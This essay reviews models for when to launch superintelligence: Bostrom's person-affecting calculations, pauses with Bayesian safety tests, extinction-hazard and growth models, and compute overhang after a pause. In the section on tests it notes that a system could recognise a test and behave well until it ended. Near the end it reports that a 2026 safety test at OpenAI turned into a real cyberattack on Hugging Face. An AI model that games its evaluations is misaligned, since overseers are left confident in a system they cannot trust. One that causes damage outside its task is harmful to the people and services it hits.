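Ordinary discounting cuts the 97% figure by more than half, because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that they count for almost nothing. It changes the best length of delay much less. People hope to reach the same long life whether advanced AI comes sooner or later, so reducing the value of that life matters less when they are choosing a date than when they could refuse the technology forever.

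The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best wait, but only up to a point. If life after the launch were ten times as good as life now, the best wait would be 4.1 years (before allowing for the diminishing value of extra years). Even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that level, the improvement in the chance of reaching that future from a year of research outweighs the loss from that year's deaths and discounting.

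Bostrom concludes that these refinements do not overturn the basic pattern. That is fair when safety research is reasonably fast, but not when it is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the basic model favors launching at once. Adding discounting changes the best choice to waiting 29 years. Also assuming better lives after launch changes it back to launching at once, and then giving extra years of life less value changes it to waiting 4.4 years. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, and if progress is slow, the best choice depends heavily on the other assumptions.

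### Whose lives count for more

People differ widely from the average. Someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying has a threshold of 50% under the simple rule, and in the standard example would want to launch today. Someone with a 0.5% yearly chance of dying has a threshold of about 5%, and would do best to wait over 23 years if that chance stayed the same. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

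Many governments and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, an approach called prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would all benefit, and people in poor countries can expect to die sooner than people in rich ones despite being younger on average. He does not quantify this effect.

How long to wait before launching advanced AI depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, old people get extra weight and the wait gets shorter. On another view, called the "full cup", people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from living longer. The young then have the strongest claim, and the wait gets significantly longer, because a failed launch could take away the normal lifespan they would probably otherwise have.

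Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would trade a month or less. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it did not test whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

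### Pausing once the system exists

The calculation so far assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that research progresses steadily. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build the system from any pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of that pause, because researchers who could previously study only weaker systems can now examine the real one under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

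In one of his eight scenarios, the system is available immediately and the risk falls in four stages. The last column shows how a risk that starts at 50% changes.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

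In this scenario the best pause is just under four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. After the 1.3-year pause, the launch would still have about a one in four chance of killing everyone. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one stage gives way to the next, so the result that pauses should last months or a few years depends largely on how long Bostrom assumed the stages would last. He has no measurements of them because nobody has built such a system.

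If research is most productive once the system exists, people may gain by building it sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk would fall by 5% a year over that time. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan in his model is to build the system immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. By his figures, this brings the launch forward by ten years compared with building at the normal speed and then pausing for the same time, but it raises the risk at launch from about 16% to 26%.

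This plan depends on the pause at the end. If companies hurried to build the system and competition then pushed them to launch it without pausing, the risk would still be 50%. Bostrom thinks a frontrunner's lead is currently a few months at most, and a company that paused alone for longer than that would be overtaken.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If the background risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the system existed, the 1.3-year pause in the first scenario would lengthen to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. If the risk doubled, the pause would stay at 1.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because nearly superintelligent systems could help people make weapons immediately, while new medicines would need long trials.

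### Launching when tests allow it

A fixed date makes sense only if people know how dangerous the system is. In his last model, Bostrom assumes that they do not. The system's initial risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk at that moment.

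In the scenario above, the first test comes about ten weeks into the pause, when the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing makes the safer possibilities more likely and lowers the average to 24% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, while failing raises it to 64%. Researchers keep working after either result, and each later test changes the average again.

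The best plan is therefore a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each possible run of results. In the same scenario, this policy delays launch by an average of 1.4 years if the system's risk was 1% at the start, 4.9 years if it was 50% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. People who knew that the risk was 1% would launch immediately, so even a safe system is delayed while they find out that it is safe.

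Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the same scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly, because people no longer delay safe systems as a precaution against dangerous ones. Across all eight scenarios, tests change the average risk at launch by less than four percentage points.

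These gains are small partly because the tests are rare and weak. They can expose an obviously terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom points out that researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix. But he assumes in his model that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would pass however dangerous it was, and each pass would make people more confident without good reason. The policy also works only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

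### Future generations

Bostrom acknowledges that his models do not support any particular policy. They treat the launch as a single event on a date somebody can choose, but nobody fully controls the timing. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. His readers, however, were most troubled that he had left out future generations.

These models count extinction only as the early death of people now alive, and leave out everyone who might have lived later. Oliver Habryka, commenting on LessWrong, compared this to working out what someone should do if they want to live and do not mind killing others. He added that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality.

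Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that the implications of each part are worth working out. He had published several papers from the opposite perspective. In one, from 2003, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Readers disagreed about how much most people care about the distant future. One argued that people care mainly about the living, citing falling birth rates, weak climate policy, and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest terms. Habryka answered that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Both could be right, because people may care about humanity's survival without putting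 it ahead of their own families.

Another commenter used the simple model to show that even modest concern for future generations changes the answer a lot. He took the case where the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about their own lifespan do best by waiting eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years and a risk of about 19%. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect to live for 1,008 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

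This objection to an early launch seems more serious than any dispute about discount rates. It is compatible with all of Bostrom's medical assumptions, and the sacrifice it involves would still leave people with far longer lives than they have now. It can also fit within a person-affecting view if existing people care enough about what happens after them.

### Things people value besides their own years

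The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides a long and pleasant life, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought concern for children favours waiting and concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better.

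The reply about families is reasonable, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue, which has no equivalent in favor of hurrying. Leaving that wish out makes the models simpler but a worse guide to what people now alive would choose.

Kulveit also criticised the surgery analogy because it leaves the decision to a social planner rather than the patient. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice without specifying who should make it. This is true, but a heart patient can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of a launch. Zeckhauser and Wagner's analogy of a cancer patient has the same weakness.

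The models also treat death as the worst possible result, but another commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to about 49%, even without discounting.

### Medical gains that nobody has demonstrated

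The whole calculation depends on the cure for ageing. Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. Some readers thought the number was too low, since people might copy their minds into computers and live far longer. Lowering it would change the answer more than raising it. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait in the standard example would be more than 19 years instead of 9.4.

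One commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatment, since the rich might keep it for themselves or some countries might exclude others. An average can hide this problem almost completely. If half the world could expect 1,400 more years of life and the other half still only 40, the average would be 720 years and the now-or-never limit would still be 94%, even though half of humanity would bear that risk without any benefit.

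Others thought people could live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or by freezing their bodies in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. He noted that research on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen, but hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research. A critic replied that Bostrom models safety research in great detail yet never estimates how likely life-extending medicine is. This is a serious gap, because a lower death rate makes the pause in his model much longer.

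Another reader noticed a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, the simplest model implies that it is better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that such a lottery would have very unequal results. Both replies rely on moral principles that the formula leaves out, so a high risk limit does not amount to permission to launch.

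### Whether readers will keep the conditions

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for moving faster and forget how narrow its question was. Habryka thought the writing encouraged this, because it states some claims about surgery as general truths, without reminding the reader that they hold only if future generations don't count. Bostrom pointed out that the restriction to existing people is in the title. He accepted that readers might misuse the paper, as they had misused much of his other writing, and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

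The title indicates the paper's limits, but the abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Quoted alone, that line leaves out the assumption that ageing will be cured, and the finding that waiting is usually better in the same models when the risk is high and research is reducing it at a useful rate.

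## Delaying advanced AI, counted in the risk of human extinction

Counting future generations makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. This seems to favour a long delay to superintelligence, but extinction risks unrelated to AI would continue during the delay.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid war and advise them on the likely results of major decisions. If he is right, delay leaves humanity without this protection for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other dangers combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. Among the other dangers, he was most concerned about future technologies such as synthetic biology, which would have more time to develop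 during a long delay.

### Why a long future favours safety over speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for speeding up technological progress. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible would therefore seem to want progress to be as fast as possible.

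Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could last for one billion, a delay of ten million years would take up only 1% of its future, but extinction would destroy all of it. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

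This result holds only if future lives count about as much as present ones. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today would have to balance safety against speed.

The 2003 comparison also treats delay only as lost time. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a ten-year delay carries a risk of about 1%, which by Bostrom's reckoning matters more than ten million years of waiting. The delay is then worthwhile only if it makes the launch of superintelligence safer by enough to outweigh that risk. Because launching and waiting both risk losing the same future, the best launch date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving, however many people that future would hold.

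### The timing rule applied to extinction

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice. Humanity faces a background hazard of extinction, *m*, every year until it launches superintelligence. A safe launch removes all further risk, while an unsafe one kills everyone. If the launch comes after *t* years, when the transition risk has fallen to *P*, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

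e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

Waiting raises this chance as long as the probability of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than the yearly hazard. If research cuts the transition risk by a constant share *r* each year, the threshold is still *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*), but *m* is now the yearly chance of extinction instead of the yearly chance that one person dies.

With a transition risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait was about nine years at a death rate of 2.5%. With an extinction hazard of 0.1% instead, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%, which the risk takes about 39 years to reach.

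| Yearly extinction hazard | Transition risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |

With a hazard ten times higher, the best wait is less than half as long, but still nearly twice the nine years that were best for the average living person. At a hazard of 0.1%, launching 20 years too early lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 91%, while launching 20 years too late lowers it only to 94%.

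At the 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's simple model, more than 60% of the people waiting for this safety would die during a 39-year delay. The choice of whether to count future generations matters most when safety research is slow. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best for people now alive in the simple model. If future generations count and the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 170 years, though nobody could plan on steady research progress for that long.

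McAleese's comparison of the levels of risk is also incomplete because, under the rule, delay helps only if it makes the launch safer. If research made no progress, launching immediately would be the best choice in the model even at a risk of 99%, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can ever lower the hazard. If better treaties and disease control ended a 0.1% annual hazard after a century, the total risk from waiting would be about 10%. Humanity would then be more likely to survive without superintelligence than by launching it with an extinction risk much above 10%.

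A single government may also face a higher risk of destruction than humanity does. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and believes superintelligence would protect it, the same rule allows it to accept a transition risk of up to 9%. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could lead that government to launch immediately, even though humanity as a whole would do better to keep waiting.

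### What supports a hazard of 0.1%

The figure of 0.1% a year comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) chose its model's settings to match that figure, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. If the total hazard is 0.1% a year, people are causing nearly all of it. Humanity's long survival provides little evidence about dangers as new as engineered pathogens, so estimates of the human-made hazard depend mainly on judgement.

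Some expert estimates are far lower than Stern's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses annual extinction risk estimates of 0.00385% from specialists and 0.00016% from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction. With either figure, the best delay in the standard example would be more than 70 years. Such estimates depend on which dangers people include, and the one used here should exclude superintelligence because the transition risk already covers it.

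The best wait varies much less than these figures do. Stern's figure is more than 600 times the superforecasters' figure, but it gives a best wait of 39 years, compared with about 104 years for theirs. The speed of safety research, which nobody has measured either, matters at least as much.

### How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Economists have studied the related choice of whether to accept some risk of extinction in return for becoming richer. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

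Using the AI for another year therefore brings a loss worth 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and raises consumption by 10%. This is a good trade at first, but a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

How long people would use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People would then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, but run a one in three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (γ = 2 in economists' notation), they would stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of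 consumption, so they should not start. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of human extinction, but if humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI only raises growth, and if it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
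|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the first limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the wellbeing that consumption can add is capped. The wellbeing that longer lives can add is not, so most of the case for taking a large risk comes from medicine, as it does in Bostrom's calculation for people now alive.

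Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. In the case with infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, less discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

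These limits, like the 97% in Bostrom's comparison, apply to a choice between adopting the AI and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until research has lowered the risk. He also leaves out other extinction risks, so his model includes the growth and longer lives lost to a delay but not humanity's continued exposure to dangers such as an engineered pandemic.

Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made his program settle on pauses that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found that pausing was worthwhile in some cases. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce extinction risks, where faster growth increases the danger. They found very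 little tolerance for extinction risk, however fast the economy grew, when extra consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care only about humanity's survival should often want faster technological progress. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technology, from transition risk, which they define as the risk from introducing any new technology, not just superintelligence.

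When the danger is a state risk, faster progress shortens each dangerous period. For example, if a stage of technology with an extinction hazard of 0.2% a year lasts a century, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk falls below 10%. Faster progress saves humanity only if a later stage is safe. Otherwise, extinction will happen eventually at any speed. Stopping forever at a dangerous stage would also make extinction certain.

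They expect a safer stage because a richer society gives up more consumption to reduce risk. As consumption rises, each extra purchase matters less and staying alive matters more. In their model, the extinction hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses value faster than it does under logarithmic utility.

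In one illustrative simulation, the risk of a human-made catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and starts falling in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This benefit is small compared with the transition risks people discuss for superintelligence. An additional one-off risk of just over 1% would cancel it, but in the standard example, launching one year earlier raises the transition risk by nearly five percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner could therefore be wrong about AI even if they are right about technology in general.

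For transition risk, they find that faster progress can help or hurt. If running two risky experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other, speed makes no difference unless safety policy responds to it. If running them together adds danger, for instance because regulators cannot watch both, faster progress raises the total risk. They also show that good safety policy can make acceleration safer. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs about the same whether it protects people from one biological experiment or several at once.

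In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains that this rate can have an upper limit if faster experimentation makes each new technology more dangerous. The result is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI companies are working below the safest speed.

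Their result for state risk also requires safety to advance along with technology. In one of their counterexamples, safety tools improve at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. AI would resemble this case if safety research needed years of human thought that more computing power could not shorten.

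The effect of delay on extinction risk also depends on whether faster progress ends the dangerous period sooner or only starts it sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* models speeding up science by a year as adding a year in the dangerous period. In that model, the research makes extinction less likely overall only if it also cuts the annual risk of extinction by about 2%.

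Critics doubt that wealth alone will bring safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection to an earlier version of the Kuznets argument. Thorstad argues that the worst risks probably come from technology rather than consumption, so people could not make themselves much safer just by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology itself raises the hazard, meets his objection.

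A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can lead governments to fund dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. This is a stronger objection to applying the model to AI, since a government that fears a rival may develop AI faster as it gets richer and can afford to.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and there is good reason to expect policy to fall short. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argues that governments and markets are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

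### Whether AI lowers the other risks before it raises them

Binder's model assumes a single step from a world without superintelligence to one where superintelligence has removed every other danger. Real AI systems will probably become more capable in stages, and the earlier stages could be more dangerous than having no advanced AI. Bostrom warns that less capable systems could spread the ability to make deadlier bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, disrupt politics or raise international tensions enough to start a major war.

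Even a safe superintelligence might remove only part of the hazard. Bostrom's full formula can account for this when applied to humanity instead of one person, if the aim is to maximise the expected number of years before extinction. If a safe launch halves a hazard of 0.1% instead of eliminating it, the acceptable transition risk falls from about 1% to 0.5%, and the best wait lengthens from 39 years to 46. If a safe launch doesn't lower the hazard at all, protection from other extinction risks is no reason to launch.

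AI might increase the danger from engineered pandemics before it helps protect people from them, because an attacker could use its help immediately, while a vaccine would still need trials and manufacturing. But early detection and quarantine can work against many diseases, including new ones. Governments could build much of that protection before superintelligence arrives, which would make delaying it less dangerous.

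An AI model that can find flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A company that withholds such a model keeps it from attackers, but also prevents software owners from using it to find and repair flaws before attackers obtain a comparable model from another source.

The effect of withholding an AI model that could aid cyberattacks depends on how soon rivals build a similar one. Keeping the model private prevents many attacks if rivals are years behind, but if they are only months behind, defenders may lose the only time they had to prepare. Giving trusted defenders early access is a sensible compromise, though it does less for hospitals and small utilities that lack the staff to install security fixes quickly. A cyberattack is unlikely to cause extinction directly, so better cybersecurity would reduce that risk mainly by protecting targets such as weapons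 systems and laboratories.

If AI raises the extinction hazard before lowering it, the risk during a delay depends on when the delay begins. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now and would rise to 1% once dangerous but not yet superintelligent systems were in wide use. A 20-year delay that began before those systems spread would carry a 2% risk of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, while one that began afterwards would carry an 18% risk. Bostrom's plan to build the system quickly and pause only at the end would put the pause in the more dangerous period.

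## A pause in AI development that ends

A delay to superintelligence may end before anyone has made it safe to launch. A temporary ban can expire, or the governments that agreed to it can change their minds. If chips and training methods have improved in the meantime, companies could build far more capable systems within months. AI researchers call this store of unused hardware and methods an overhang. Because of the overhang, a pause might increase the transition risk it was meant to reduce.

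### How an overhang builds up

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, uses the example of a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely.

1. Companies stop training more capable systems.
2. Chipmakers go on making better and cheaper chips, and researchers may go on finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.
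3. The ban ends, and companies can use everything that has built up.
4. AI capability rises very fast, perhaps in a single jump, until it is back on its earlier trend.
5. Safety researchers have had little time to study systems of intermediate ability, and governments and the public have had little time to adapt to them.

The danger comes from how fast AI would advance once the ban ended, since even after the jump it would be no more capable than it would have been without the ban.

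The argument was prominent in 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Critics replied that companies needed about that long to prepare their next major model anyway, and that hardware would keep improving during the pause. Some supporters of a pause proposed saving it until just before AI became dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weaker ones. No general pause followed, so nobody found out whether one would have led to a jump.

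### How large the jump could be

The size of an overhang depends on what the pause covers. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the computing power of the world's AI chips triples and better methods double what companies can achieve with each chip. Usable computing power, which combines the two, then grows sixfold a year.

If a two-year pause stops only training, usable computing power grows 36-fold by the end of the pause. Governments could also cap chip production at the previous year's level, but the stock of chips would still grow. If the stock tripled in the year before the pause, two thirds of the chips were made that year, so each year of capped production adds two thirds of the stock that existed when the pause began. After two years the stock would be 2.3 times its original size, compared with nine times without the cap.

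| What the two-year pause covers | Growth in chips | Growth from better methods | Size of the jump | Normal progress it equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9× | 4× | 36× | 24 months |
| Training, with chip production capped | 2.3× | 4× | 9.3× | 15 months |
| Training and algorithm research, with chip production capped | 2.3× | none | 2.3× | 6 months |

If governments stopped chip production entirely, the jump would be fourfold with algorithm research continuing and would disappear without it.

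Suppose the first large training run after the pause takes six months and uses everything available. If the pause covered only training, companies would make two and a half years of progress in those six months, five times the usual speed. The true figure would probably be lower, because the pause would have forbidden the large training runs that researchers need to find out which new methods work.

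A jump can add some danger without making the pause a mistake. If the transition risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its value each year, two years of research lower it to about 41%. The jump would have to add nine percentage points to cancel that gain. But the gain would be smaller if safety research slowed during the pause, which might happen because researchers would have no new systems to study.

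### Why an overhang is not quite like masked warming

An overhang, like masked warming, builds up out of sight while the precaution lasts. But masked warming returns automatically once spraying stops, whereas unused chips do nothing until a company pays to run them, and training a large system takes money, staff and months of work. Governments could therefore end a pause in stages, much as they could wind down a spraying programme slowly. For example, they could let the largest training run grow twelvefold a year instead of the usual sixfold. A 36-fold backlog would then halve every year, and companies would take about five years to work through it.

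The jump needs human decisions, but that is less reassuring when many people can make them. Each company would have a reason to train as large a system as it could before its rivals did, so lifting the pause gradually would need much the same enforcement as the pause itself. If the pause had collapsed because of a war or a quarrel between governments, that enforcement would probably be gone. Quickly reinstating the pause would also work less well than quickly resuming geoengineering. Restarting the spraying within months would prevent nearly all of the warming, while a new ban on training would leave companies with the systems they had already trained.

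### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts searched for overhang in the history of other technologies, using a database with 135 entries on costs and production and 21 case studies of technical progress. It examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend that an outside event had interrupted, followed by rapid growth back to the trend as people took advantage of better inputs.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped record-breaking in 1939, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. During the pause, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people had spent much money on the record, so a more valuable technology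 might have caught up sooner or fallen less far behind.

Progress in fibre-optic cables fits the pattern better on a graph, but nobody had paused it. It slowed because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once, and jumped when engineers had made all three. American Prohibition was a real ban that the government later reversed, and industry in general improved a great deal while it lasted. AI Impacts could not find good data on the cost of making alcohol, but people drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that the cost fell suddenly.

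Readers of the study suggested warships as a possible example of a jump after a pause. A 1922 treaty restricted naval construction while aircraft kept improving, and American shipyards then built aircraft carriers very quickly in the Second World War. But the United States would have built many ships in that war with or without the treaty. The case illustrates how much a jump depends on someone deciding to pay for it.

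AI Impacts concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. It offered three explanations, which it called speculative.

- Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it.
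- A ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Investors might return quickly when it ends, but researchers who had changed careers would not.
- AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on AI would slow progress in chips too. Racing cars, by contrast, made no difference to the market for jet engines.

The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because an overhang can form only if an outside event stops a technology while its most important input keeps improving, and few technologies have ever been in that position. A reader on the AI Impacts site added that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

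The explanation about chips also depends on what the pause covers. A ban on all AI would sharply cut demand for chips, but a ban on training new systems would not if companies still needed chips to run the systems they had already sold. The most popular kind of pause stops the training of better models and leaves existing products alone, so it is the most likely to leave an overhang.

### Why the date of a halt matters

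Governments could also stop the growth of computing power but let companies keep training AI with what they have. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, gives some idea of how much delay this would cause. In one set of runs, its default forecast was that AI would take over all of a leading company's coding in 2030 and that superintelligence would follow 1.33 years later.

| When computing power stops growing | Automated coding arrives | From there to superintelligence |
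|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Halting growth in computing power in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, while halting it in 2029 delays it by only one. Companies keep the chips they already own, so on the first day researchers have as much computing power as they would have had anyway. If it would otherwise have tripled every year, after one year they have a third of what they would have had, and after two years a ninth. The shortage therefore takes time to slow research, so a company little more than a year from automated coding in 2029 gets most of the way there first. A halt in 2029 also leaves companies with two more years' worth of chips than a halt in 2027.

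In a simplified version of the calculation, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from more computing power for experiments, and the rest comes from more people. Without growth in computing power, progress in algorithms slows gradually, averaging about half its normal speed over the first twelve years and eventually falling to about 30%. The calculation's inputs come partly from interviews and surveys, and different inputs would give different dates.

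The earlier advice was to pause late, because safety researchers would rather have the extra time once they can study advanced systems. But a halt to computing growth delays AI development much longer if it starts early. A late halt still has some value, since in the model it triples the time between automated coding and superintelligence. A complete stop to training and research would avoid this tradeoff, because it would delay development by the length of the stop whenever it began.

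Computing power never starts growing again in these runs, so they cannot show how large a jump would follow if it did. But they suggest that a two-year limit on chips would leave algorithm research largely intact, as assumed in the example of a 9.3-fold jump.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies tried short pauses of their own in 2026. In July, a safety test at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI slowed its AI training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

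OpenAI stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release for two weeks, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. Part of the work then resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August. Smaller runs continued throughout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that a new model would still come out soon but that later releases would be delayed.

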